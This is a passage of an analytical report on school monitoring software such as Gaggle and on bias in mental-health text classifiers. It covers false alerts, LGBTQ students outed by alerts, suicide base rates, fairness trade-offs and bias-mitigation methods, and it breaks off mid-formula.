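The clearest figures on false alarms come from the Lawrence school district, where Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* reports that one student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the phrase "mental health".

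Gaggle says two people had examined each of these items before the school saw it. It told the senators that its reviewers were there to prevent false positives from being sent, so the Lawrence figures reflect poorly on the human review as well as the software. But a precision of about one in three is not unusual when the condition is rare, and it is close to that of the PHQ-9. Some of Lawrence's alerts also concerned nudity, drugs or violence, so the figure doesn't measure how well Gaggle detects self-harm.

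The published figures are not broken down by race, gender or sexual orientation, so they can't show whether the false alarms fell more heavily on one group. They also leave out the students in crisis whom the software missed and the harmless documents it ignored, so nobody can calculate true or false positive rates from them. A district could break down its alerts by race and sex by matching them to its enrolment records, which normally include both. Sexual orientation would be much harder, because schools rarely record it and students may not want them to.

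The Lawrence school district doesn't seem to have checked whether the software was effective or biased. When Budington asked in 2024 for any audits of either, the district replied that it had none, and that it had no records of trying to investigate claims of bias. It did have counts of alerts by category, and it wrote that Gaggle had helped it identify children in crisis. Gaggle declined to answer the questions fully, citing intellectual property, and instead offered a survey and two success stories.

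### When an alert reveals an identity

Most false alarms can be cleared up. If a student's essay on drug policy triggers an alert, a member of staff reads it and dismisses the alert, and the only harm is some embarrassment. But if the essay also says that the student is gay, the adults who investigate learn that too, and they still know it after the alert is dismissed.

Logsdon-Wallace's case shows how this can happen even when an identity keyword doesn't determine the flag. He used a class assignment to describe a past suicide attempt and how music therapy had helped him cope. Gaggle flagged the assignment, which also mentioned his gender identity, and his parents were told. They already supported him, but he told Keierleber that some of his friends were out at school and not at home. In a survey by the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, only 37% of respondents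 described their homes as affirming.

In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle. In Vancouver, Washington, Bryan and Lurye accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Alerts there had potentially revealed the sexual orientation or gender identity of at least six students to school officials. A counsellor there said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of all cases.

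Even a correct alert can do this kind of harm. One of the Vancouver documents was an online diary in which a gay teenager described struggling with homophobic parents. The student may well have needed help, but calling the parents, often the natural response to signs of distress, could have made things worse. State laws can further limit what a school can do. Maass and colleagues point to an Alabama law that forbids school officials from withholding information about a child's gender identity from parents.

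It is unclear how often alerts reveal an identity. Keierleber cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, in which nearly a third of LGBTQ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. The figure is hard to interpret because one well-known incident at a school could lead dozens of students to answer yes. The six cases in Vancouver are a minimum for one district because they include only what students wrote in the released documents.

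### Evidence that alerts have helped

Some alerts have probably prevented serious harm. In Minneapolis, Gaggle found a student's suicide note in the middle of the night, and the district's head of security phoned the parents, who knew their child was struggling but not how badly. Gaggle's letter describes a Texas mother who, after an alert, reached her daughter just as the daughter was about to take an overdose. Near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages so that staff would see them through the software.

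The company's totals are much less convincing. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in 2020–21. It told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that it counts a life as saved if the district reports one or if the student wrote down a clear and definite plan, so the total can include students whose outcomes are unknown. The number is also implausibly high. In its letter, Gaggle cites just over 6,000 suicides a year among Americans aged 12 to 24, a group of roughly 55 million. At that rate, about 550 of the 5 million students it monitored would have died by suicide in a year without any intervention. The 1,408 cases were probably crises of varying severity, many of which would not have ended in death.

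The survey that Gaggle sent to Lawrence has the same problem. In it, school staff reported that safety software had prevented a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years, which is more than 20 times the national suicide rate for that age group.

Hospitalizations are no better as a measure of success. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations, according to WUSF. Some of those students may have been in immediate danger and others may have been through a frightening experience for nothing, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 study by the research organization RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from such monitoring. The rescues are good evidence that alerts sometimes help, but there is no reliable estimate of how often they do, or of how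 many of these students would have got help anyway. In several cases in BuzzFeed News's documents, the school already knew that the student was struggling.

### Which rules require or allow testing for bias?

Two rules, one European and one American, deal directly with testing for this kind of bias, but neither seems to apply to the use of Gaggle or GoGuardian in American schools.

European data-protection law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, which makes it hard to compare a classifier's errors between groups. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. Using such data is optional, but the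 same article requires these developers to examine their datasets for bias.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so it doesn't apply to American schools. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, grading, placement and detecting cheating in tests, but not scanning for self-harm. A European version of Gaggle might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules unless it qualified on other grounds, for example as a medical device.

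The American rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal funding. Since May 2025, the 2024 version of the rule has required these programs to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity, so the duty probably no longer covers bias against transgender patients as such.

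A hospital that used a classifier to assess suicide risk from patients' messages would normally have to follow this rule. A principal who receives a Gaggle alert is not making a clinical decision in a health program, so the rule probably doesn't apply. The answer is less clear for a school clinic that accepts Medicaid and uses alerts to decide whom to treat.

Schools must obey Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. In 2022, a coalition of civil rights groups argued that using monitoring software to out LGBTQ students, or to discipline them disproportionately, could violate it. But Title IX doesn't specifically require anyone to test a classifier's error rates. The Children's Internet Protection Act, which GoGuardian cites to justify its keywords, requires many schools to filter obscene images and monitor what minors do online. Maass and colleagues argue that the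 act doesn't require scanning text for keywords.

Students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring is unconstitutional surveillance, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213*. A ruling in their favor could restrict the software even if no one has measured whether it makes more mistakes about some students than others.

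## When is identity relevant to risk, and when is it a spurious cue?

Gaggle defended its list of LGBTQ terms by saying that LGBTQ young people are more likely to consider suicide. That is true, and it makes bias harder to identify in mental-health classifiers than in toxicity classifiers. The word "gay" doesn't make a comment rude, but a gay teenager is, on average, at higher risk of suicide than a straight one. A classifier that gives the word some weight may therefore be using real information. How much weight the word should get depends on how much it adds to the information in the rest of the post.

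### How large the differences are

Some of the best figures for adults come from *Self-harm and suicide by sexual orientation, England and Wales* (2025), for which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) linked 2021 census answers to hospital and death records up to the end of 2023. For American teenagers, *The Epidemiology of Suicidality Among Black LGB+ Adolescents* (2026) cites the 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in high schools every two years. "LGB+" covers lesbian, gay and bisexual people and those with other orientations that aren't straight.

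| Population | Outcome | LGB+ | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, aged 16 and over | Death by suicide, March 2021 to December 2023 | 50 per 100,000 | 23 per 100,000 |
| England and Wales, aged 16 and over | Hospital visit for self-harm, same period | 1,509 per 100,000 | 598 per 100,000 |
| US high school students, 2023 | Seriously considered suicide | 41% | 13% |
| US high school students, 2023 | Attempted suicide | 20% | 6% |

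After adjustment for age, LGB+ people in England and Wales were 2.2 times as likely as straight people to die by suicide, but their risk was about 1 in 2,000 over almost three years. The school figures are much higher because suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. Even so, 59% of LGB+ students had not seriously considered suicide. Among all students, 20% had. The percentages imply that LGB+ students were about a quarter of the total and that roughly half of the students who had considered suicide were not LGB+.

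The average for LGB+ people also hides differences between identities. In a separate survey of 1,381 Black adolescents, the odds of having seriously thought about suicide were 5.5 times as high for bisexual respondents as for straight ones, and 12.7 times as high for those who used a term the survey didn't list. That last group made up less than 3% of respondents, so its figure is very rough.

Rates can change quickly. CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) reports that the share of all high school students who had seriously considered suicide fell from 20% in 2023 to 14% in 2025. According to Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health*, the national report on the 2025 survey largely leaves out disparities between groups of students, so it doesn't show whether the gap for LGB+ students narrowed.

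Which group is at higher risk can depend on the outcome. In the ONS data, women had a higher rate of hospital visits for self-harm than men (759 versus 566 per 100,000), but men were almost three times as likely to die by suicide. A developer who adjusted scores for gender would have to adjust them in opposite directions for these two outcomes.

### Minority stress

Researchers usually explain the higher rates with minority stress theory, which the sociologist Ilan Meyer set out for gay men in 1995. It attributes them to the way other people treat a minority, not to the identity itself. Saha, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The Language of LGBTQ+ Minority Stress Experiences on Social Media*, divide this stress into three types:

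- **Prejudice events** are acts of rejection, such as slurs, violence or legal discrimination.
- **Perceived stigma** is the expectation of rejection, which can lead people to hide their identity or constantly monitor how they talk and dress.
- **Internalized stigma** is a person's own negative feelings about their identity, such as self-hatred.

If the theory is right, risk should vary within a minority according to what its members have been through. Project SPARK offers a test because all its participants are LGBTQ+. It surveyed 1,689 people aged 13 to 24 every six months from September 2023 to March 2026 (Dana, 2026, *New Study of LGBTQ+ Youth Sheds Light on Risks and Protections*). The Trevor Project's earlier *Project SPARK Interim Report* (2025), on the same participants, found that exposure to conversion therapy (attempts to change someone's orientation or gender identity) predicted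 depression and suicidal thoughts. Homelessness predicted anxiety and suicidal thoughts, while support from family and friends was associated with lower risk.

These associations fit the theory, but they don't prove cause and effect, since depression can also strain a family. They also suggest that identity is a poor substitute for information about stressors. The Trevor Project found that only 31% of participants in the first survey reported harassment or threats over their sexual orientation. A year later, White participants had higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts than participants of color, so belonging to more than one minority did not always mean higher risk.

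### Detecting the stress instead of the identity

Saha and colleagues built classifiers to recognize minority stress in posts. They collected 12,645 posts from r/lgbt, a Reddit forum, and labelled a random 350 by hand. A post counted only if the writer described stress they were experiencing themselves at the time, and 145 of the 350 met this criterion. The best classifier, a neural network, reached an AUC of 0.80, with a precision of 0.75 and a true positive rate of 0.74.

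They then ran the classifier on the whole collection and compared the phrases in flagged and unflagged posts. "Tell mom" and "im afraid" were typical of flagged posts. Group names such as "gay lesbian" and "lgbtq community" were more typical of unflagged posts, which tended to ask for advice or discuss general issues. So on a forum where most writers share an identity, naming the group was, if anything, a sign that the writer was not describing stress.

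That comparison is partly circular, because the classifier used common phrases as inputs and also produced the labels. Its most informative inputs included scores from other classifiers that Saha and colleagues had trained to recognize posts from forums such as r/depression and r/anxiety, so it probably shares the weaknesses of those proxy labels. It also wrongly flagged writers who described stress they had since overcome or a friend's abuse, and it missed some who phrased their experience as a question.

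The study shows that a classifier can detect descriptions of minority stress with moderate accuracy where identity terms alone would help little. It doesn't show how to grade severity, because the labels record whether a post describes minority stress, not how ill the writer is.

### Does identity improve prediction?

One argument for using identity is that it makes predictions more accurate. This is most plausible when a post contains little other evidence. Suppose a classifier starts from the American averages, 13% for a straight student and 41% for an LGB+ student, and the words of a post are equally strong evidence in both groups. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the student has seriously considered suicide:

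| How much more common the post's wording is among students who have considered suicide | Straight student | LGB+ student |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common (no evidence) | 13% | 41% |
| 2 times | 23% | 58% |
| 20 times | 75% | 93% |
| 200 times | 97% | 99% |

Identity makes almost no difference when the post is explicit, but when the post is vague, identity can determine whether the student crosses a 50% threshold. The resulting alert rests mainly on a group average, and the post gives the counsellor little to ask the student about.

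The calculation also assumes that the national averages apply to the people who write the posts. Straight people who post on a suicide forum are often in distress too, so the gap between groups there could be much smaller. And if a post describes being thrown out of home, adding the group average may count the same risk twice, because homelessness is one of the reasons the average is high.

*Sexual and Gender Minority Status and Suicide Mortality* (2024) tested whether identity still helps predict suicide when a model has much more information. Researchers used software to find mentions of LGBT status in the clinic notes of 8.8 million American veterans. They paired 21,942 veterans who had died by suicide with the same number who had not, then trained a neural network on 203 predictors, including depression, homelessness and earlier suicidal thoughts. Compared with having no recorded status,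 a record of being LGBT lowered the model's risk measure by 0.462 and a record of not being LGBT lowered it by 0.459, so whether the patient was LGBT made almost no difference.

The apparent benefit of having any recorded status is probably at least partly an artefact. The software searched notes written up to January 2021, by which time everyone in the suicide group had died, so the other veterans had more time to have their status recorded. This affects both recorded groups, so comparing them with each other is more trustworthy than comparing them with veterans who had no recorded status.

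That result is consistent with minority stress theory. Minority stress can lead to suicide partly through depression and homelessness, so a model that already includes them leaves less for identity to explain. A classifier that processes one short post has far less information, so identity could still improve its predictions. The veterans were also mostly men, with an average age of about 61, so the result may not hold for teenagers.

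Using group averages would also lower some people's scores. Black veterans made up 5% of the suicide group but 16% of the comparison group. A classifier that relied on this difference would need stronger evidence to flag a Black veteran than a White one. The reasoning that supports raising scores in groups with high rates also supports lowering them in groups with low rates, and the classifier would then miss more of the people in those groups who are in danger.

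Supporters of using identity can also point out that a classifier that ignores it may miss people who need help if it doesn't recognize how members of their group express distress. Raising every member's score would catch some of these people, but it would also flag more members who don't need help, and the classifier would be no better at distinguishing them from members who do.

Disclosing a diagnosis is more relevant to severity than disclosing an identity, because a diagnosis concerns the writer's own health. Mental illness and earlier suicidal thoughts were among the strongest predictors in the veterans' data. However, a disclosed diagnosis may be years old.

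### Do recorded rates reflect illness or access to care?

Critics of using identity can object that recorded rates partly reflect who gets care. *LGBTQ+ Youth Health & Well-Being* (2026), a summary from the advocacy group The Children's Partnership, reports that only half of the LGBTQ+ young people in California who wanted mental-health care received it. Many of those who went without care could appear healthy in a dataset that labels people by diagnosis. The summary also cites a national survey in which 23% of LGBTQ+ young people reported feeling unsafe going to a doctor or hospital. If people in England and Wales avoid hospitals for similar reasons, the hospital figures for self-harm understate the gap there.

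But access to care can't explain the whole difference. Large gaps also appear in the school survey, which students answer whether or not they have seen a doctor, and in death records, which don't depend on a psychiatric diagnosis. The objection is therefore strong against classifiers trained on diagnoses or diagnosis disclosures, but weak against the claim that average risk differs.

Critics are also right that an average doesn't show whether a particular person is ill, or why. ONS states that its figures can't show whether sexual orientation is a causal risk factor. A non-causal cue can still be a useful predictor, but it may fail when circumstances change. If families became more accepting, for example, a classifier that used the word "gay" as a proxy for family rejection would increasingly overestimate risk.

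### What happens when base rates differ?

Critics also worry that false alerts will fall mostly on one group. Whether they do depends on which measure of fairness the developer chooses. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it satisfies equalized odds. The base rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
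|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 240 |
| False alerts | 90 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that are correct (precision) | 47% | 77% |

An alert is right 47% of the time in group A and 77% in group B. Group B gets fewer false alerts because fewer of its members are healthy.

If the developer wants alerts to be equally reliable in both groups, the classifier would need a lower false positive rate in group A. That rate would have to be about 2.6% to raise precision there to 77% and still detect 80% of the people with the condition. Healthy people in group B, where the rate is 10%, would then be almost four times as likely to set off a false alert as those in group A.

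Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, which she derived for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is precision, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same TPR unless the classifier produces no false positives.

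Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three requirements:

1. Scores are calibrated in each group. For example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the condition.
2. People with the condition have the same average score in both groups.
3. People without the condition have the same average score in both groups.

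A classifier can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. The reason is fairly simple. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y, which means p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), this gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too.

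Relaxing the requirements slightly doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a classifier can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judgements, so a panel of psychiatrists would face the same conflict. Deleting identity terms can't resolve the conflict either, because the result holds even for a classifier that never receives them.

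A gap in precision is therefore not enough to show unintended bias, because identical error rates produce such a gap whenever base rates differ. Developers have to decide whether unequal precision or unequal error rates would do less harm, which depends on what an alert leads to. If an alert brings the police, then at group A's precision more than half of the visits are unnecessary.

The base rates also have to be accurate. If they come from proxy labels, group B's 30% may reflect only its members' greater willingness to disclose a diagnosis.

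### When should two versions of a post get the same score?

Error rates describe groups, but counterfactual fairness concerns individual texts. Garg and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every counterfactual version x′, where f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. They made the versions by replacing one identity term with another. Their original toxicity classifier was far from fair by this definition, with scores of 0.98 and 0.02 for the "gay" and "straight" versions of one sentence.

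But some pairs should get different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. When they trained a model to give nearly the same score to every version of a comment, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, so ignoring the identity term probably caused many of the new errors.

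Asymmetric cases are probably common in mental-health posts. The invented examples below show the difference.

| Post | Replacement | Should the scores match? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm gay and I have three exams this week." | "straight" | Yes. The identity has no stated connection with the stress. |
| "I'm gay and I want to die." | "straight" | Yes. The evidence of risk is the wish to die. |
| "I came out as gay and my brother won't speak to me." | "straight" | Not necessarily. The new version describes an implausible event. |
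| "I hate myself for being gay." | "straight" | Not necessarily. The original describes internalized stigma. |

Garg and colleagues could avoid many asymmetric cases in toxic-comment classification by concentrating on harmless comments, where they expected fewer such cases. They warn that the labels may not separate these cases as well in other tasks. In the table, the two versions of the post about wanting to die should get the same score, even though the post is severe. The post about the brother may be mild, but its versions don't have to get the same score. A developer therefore can't use the severity label to decide which pairs to compare, so someone has to read them.

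For the post about the brother, a better comparison would keep the rejection but change its cause, for example "I left our church and my brother won't speak to me." The two events may not be equally painful, but a large difference in predicted severity would need an explanation. A developer could also keep "I'm gay" in both versions and change whether the brother is supportive. If that change barely affects the score, but adding "I'm gay" to an unrelated post raises it, the classifier is responding to the identity and not to the rejection.

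Even a real stressor doesn't establish a severity level. In the rubric Krishnan and colleagues used, the level depends on suicidal thoughts, methods and attempts. Family rejection makes such thoughts more likely, but it wouldn't by itself justify changing a label from "ideation" to "behavior". Inferring the rejection from identity alone, much as some models in Goel and colleagues' tests did, is even harder to justify.

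A writer's identity can matter for the response even when it shouldn't affect the severity score. A trans writer who asks for someone to talk to might prefer Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, to a general helpline. A chatbot can offer both without rating the writer as more severely ill.

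## Which interventions reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to correct a biased classifier by changing its training data, its training objective or the way they turn its scores into decisions. With a large language model, they can also change the instructions. Most of these methods narrow some gap between groups, but a smaller gap doesn't show that anyone is better off, because the classifier may only have become worse for the group it used to work best for.

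### What clinicians would accept

Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, interviewed six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists about two classifiers of clinical notes, one that detects depression and one that predicts whether a psychiatric inpatient will become violent. All eight stressed overall performance, and they often found it unacceptable to sacrifice performance to equalize results between men and women. They wanted developers to improve results for the disadvantaged group rather than worsen them for the other.

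The researchers also asked clinicians how important four fairness requirements were: equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal F1, and the same prediction when only the gendered words in a note change. For depression, all five clinicians who discussed it rated all four as important. When they had to choose between two models, they favored equal true positive rates most often and the gendered-words requirement least often. For violence, all six wanted equal false positive rates, because a false alarm could lead to medication or restrictions on a patient's social life. None considered the gendered-words requirement important.

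Four of the five clinicians also said it was not unfair for a depression classifier to use gender, which they regard as clinically relevant. Developers who delete every sign of gender may therefore be correcting something that clinicians don't consider a problem.

These are the views of eight people, seven of them working in the Netherlands. The researchers did not interview patients, and they told the clinicians to assume that the depression classifier would only raise alerts. Still, the clinicians' main demand, that any correction should help the disadvantaged group and not just hurt the other one, is a useful test.

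### Rebalancing the training data

The most obvious correction is to change who is in the training data. Aguirre and colleagues tried this on Multitask, the Twitter dataset on which their depression classifier did worst for men of color. They trained the classifier on three different selections of users. One had equal numbers from each of the four groups. The other two matched the makeup of a representative dataset, one as estimated from each of the two national surveys of depression (survey A found no significant difference by race).

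| | All users | Equal groups | Matched to survey A | Matched to survey B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, White women | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1, women of color | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| F1, White men | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| F1, men of color | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "Opportunity" gap | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Equal groups gave the best fairness scores, cutting the "opportunity" gap from 0.18 to 0.12. But the F1 gap between White women and men of color shrank by 0.18 mostly because the score for White women fell by 0.15. The paper misdefines equal opportunity, so it is unclear which kind of error became more equal.

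The classifier trained on equal groups was worse for all four groups than either classifier matched to a survey. A developer who chose by the fairness scores alone would still pick the equal-groups classifier. Matching to a survey is better by the clinicians' test, since it raised F1 for men of color by about 0.10, but it also lowered F1 for White users by about 0.09.

Part of that drop in performance probably comes from training on less data. To make the groups equal in size without duplicating anyone, a developer has to cut every group to the size of the smallest. A fair comparison would use an unbalanced training set of the same size.

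Balancing a small dataset by removing participants can discard most of the data. Junias and colleagues balanced their clinical interviews by gender and depression, keeping 19 people in each of four groups and leaving out 110 of the 186 participants in each trial. They did not try to balance by race, because only three Hispanic participants were depressed. Recruiting more people avoids this loss but takes time and money. Aguirre and colleagues consider new, more representative datasets the best long-term solution.

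### Reweighting instead of discarding

Reweighting keeps everyone in the training data but makes some examples count more than others. In the standard version, an example from group *g* with label *y* gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

Each example's weight is the share of examples that would have its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. In the Dutch violence data that Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues used, 259 of 2,081 cases involving men were violent (12.4%), compared with 166 of 2,199 involving women (7.5%). Violent cases involving men therefore get a weight of 0.80, and those involving women get 1.32. After weighting, violence is equally common in both groups, so gender no longer helps to predict it.

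Reweighting worked fairly well. It raised the ratio of the lower true positive rate to the higher one from 0.68 to 0.76, and the same ratio for false positive rates from 0.45 to 0.61. F1 stayed at 0.61. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to reducing bias without lowering performance, though it concerns violence, not illness.

For depression, the researchers used 715 notes from an intensive care unit in Boston. None of the five methods they tried, including reweighting, had a significant effect on the gap in true positive rates. The ratio of the rates was 0.79 at the start and between 0.79 and 0.81 afterwards.

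There may have been no gender gap to correct. Each test sample contained only about 13 depressed men and 12 depressed women, and the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance differences push it below 1. If a classifier detected 60% of each group, samples of this size would give an average ratio of roughly 0.8. The researchers found no significant difference between the men's and women's true positive rates.

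In the anorexia data, reweighting may have made the classifier miss slightly more women with anorexia, which is the more serious error. Solans Noguero and colleagues report that the false negative rate fell from 13.6% to 11.1% for women and rose from 1.2% to 4.0% for men. As before, however, the published figures are consistent with each other only if the calculation treated healthy users as the positive class. If so, those rates are the shares of healthy users wrongly flagged. The share of users with anorexia whom the classifier missed then rose from about 30% to 32% for women and fell from about 18% to 16% for men.

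The weights support that reading. In these data, 45% of the women and 23% of the men had anorexia, so the formula gives women with anorexia a weight of 0.79 and men with anorexia a weight of 1.54. That should make a classifier less likely to flag women. Reweighting removes the association between group and label, so it helps a group only if that association was harming it.

### Swapping or neutralizing gendered words

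To stop a classifier from reacting to particular words, a developer can add a copy of every training text with those words swapped. "She" becomes "he", "man" becomes "woman", and the label stays the same. "He" and "she" then appear equally often with each label in the training data, so neither word predicts a label better than the other.

In a 2023 study of hospital notes, Sogancioglu and colleagues tested the effect of adding gender-swapped copies of the notes to the training data. They trained 16 classifiers, one for each combination of four conditions and four types of embedding, and measured how often a prediction changed when they swapped the gendered words in a test note. With the original training data, predictions changed up to 14% of the time. With the swapped copies added, the rate was zero for 11 of the classifiers and at most 2% for the rest. The highest original rate, for one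 of the alcohol-abuse classifiers, fell from 14% to about 1%.

Performance did not consistently fall. F1 rose for nine of the 16 classifiers and fell for seven, with changes ranging from −0.05 to +0.17.

The test was easy because the researchers used the same short list of words to make the training copies and the test pairs. A classifier could pass it and still react to words outside that list, such as "husband" or "pregnant". Passing also doesn't mean the classifier works equally well for men and women. In the 2024 violence experiment, training on swapped copies cut the rate of changed predictions from 8% to 3%, but the ratio of true positive rates went from 0.68 to 0.66.

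Swapping gendered words suits clinical notes, in which a nurse writes "she" about a patient. Sogancioglu and colleagues warn that it is much harder to apply when people write about themselves. Swapping identity terms can also change the situation a post describes. If "gay" is replaced in "I came out as gay and my brother won't speak to me", the original severity label may no longer fit. Developers would have to find the posts in which the identity is incidental and swap terms only there.

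Neutralizing replaces gendered words with neutral ones, such as "patient" for "she". Whether it helps depends on which notes the developer neutralizes. In 2023, the researchers neutralized only the training notes, and one classifier's predictions differed between the male and female versions of a note far more often than before. In 2024, they neutralized the test notes as well, and the rate of changed predictions necessarily fell to zero because the two versions of each note had become identical. F1 hardly changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.68 for depression and staying at 0.61 for violence.

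A developer who neutralizes texts therefore has to do so every time the classifier runs. Even then, other words can reveal the group, and the classifier loses information that may be relevant, such as whether a writer's distress is related to being trans.

### Neutral words and shorter notes for children with anxiety

The largest test of neutralizing used notes on children at a hospital in Cincinnati. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, trained classifiers to predict from a child's earlier notes whether they would receive an anxiety diagnosis. They trained a separate classifier for each of five ages (5, 8, 10, 12 and 15), using equal numbers of healthy children and children with anxiety. The classifiers were weak, averaging 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, and they missed anxiety in girls more often than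 in boys at every age.

The researchers suspected differences in the notes. Notes on boys were about 500 words longer on average and often came from specialist departments such as neurology, while those on girls came mostly from general and behavioral pediatrics. They tried two corrections, separately and together:

1. Replace names with labels such as "person1" and gendered pronouns with "they".
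2. Score every sentence by how distinctive its words are, and remove the lowest-scoring 20%. A word scores highly if it is frequent in one child's notes and rare in everyone else's.

As a control, they also removed 20% of sentences at random. The table gives the averages over the five ages, calculated from the published results.

| Training notes | Boys with anxiety missed | Girls with anxiety missed | Healthy boys flagged | Healthy girls flagged |
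|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| Random sentences removed | 38% | 48% | 34% | 31% |
| Gendered words neutralized | 43% | 54% | 31% | 26% |
| Uninformative sentences removed | 36% | 42% | 44% | 38% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 49% | 36% | 30% |

Neutralizing gendered words did not help. The gap between girls and boys widened slightly, and the classifiers missed more than half of the girls with anxiety. Ive and colleagues tested on the original notes, which still had pronouns and names, so the failure may come from the same mismatch between training and test text that caused problems in the 2023 study.

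Removing uninformative sentences worked better. Ive and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap by 27%. On average, results for girls improved by about three percentage points, but the share of healthy boys who were flagged rose from 37% to 44%.

The results differed greatly between ages, which the averages do not show. Among five-year-olds, the gap shrank from 13 points to 2, almost entirely because the classifier missed more boys (34%, up from 24%). The share of girls it missed fell only from 37% to 36%. Among ten-year-olds, the gap grew from 8 points to 14.

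Chance could explain much of the average gain of three points. Removing random sentences should have nothing to do with gender, yet at age 12 it raised the share of boys missed from 28% to 44%. If retraining on slightly different notes can move an error rate by 16 points, a three-point gain is weak evidence that the intervention helped.

The result for race is weaker still. Ive and colleagues report that using both corrections reduced the gap in missed cases between White children and others by 3.4 points on average. But most of this reduction came from the ten-year-olds, the only age group in which the original classifier had missed cases more often among White children. Among 12-year-olds, it had missed cases more often among the other children, and the corrections widened that gap from 7 points to 12.

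### Changing what the classifier is trained to minimize

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The loss is normally averaged over everyone, so a small group has little influence. Junias and colleagues tried two alternatives with Mental-RoBERTa on their clinical interviews. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be each group's average loss.

- **Worst-group loss** counts only the group with the highest loss: L = max(L₁, L₂, …).
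- **Fairness-regularized loss** adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups: L = L_average + λ × max |Lᵢ − Lⱼ|.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Junias and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the one that gave the smallest gap in true positive rates.

The second formula can reward making a group worse off. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the group with the lowest loss makes up 30% of the data. Raising that group's loss by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the average but takes 0.04 off the penalty, so the total falls. Worst-group loss never rewards this, but it also doesn't count increases in any other group's loss until that group becomes the worst.

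The results fit this difference. Both methods narrowed the gaps in true positive rates by gender and race. The fairness-regularized loss narrowed them substantially but reduced accuracy, and Junias and colleagues judged worst-group loss the better compromise. Both methods also improved detection for Hispanic participants, but only three of them were depressed, so the improvement represents at most three more people correctly classified.

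Both methods require the group of every person in the training data. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, propose a penalty that needs neither group membership nor a list of identity terms. It applies to models like BERT, which repeatedly update the numbers for each word by mixing in information from the other words in the text. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each word contributes. If the weights for one word are a₁, a₂ and so on, their entropy is

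H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ.

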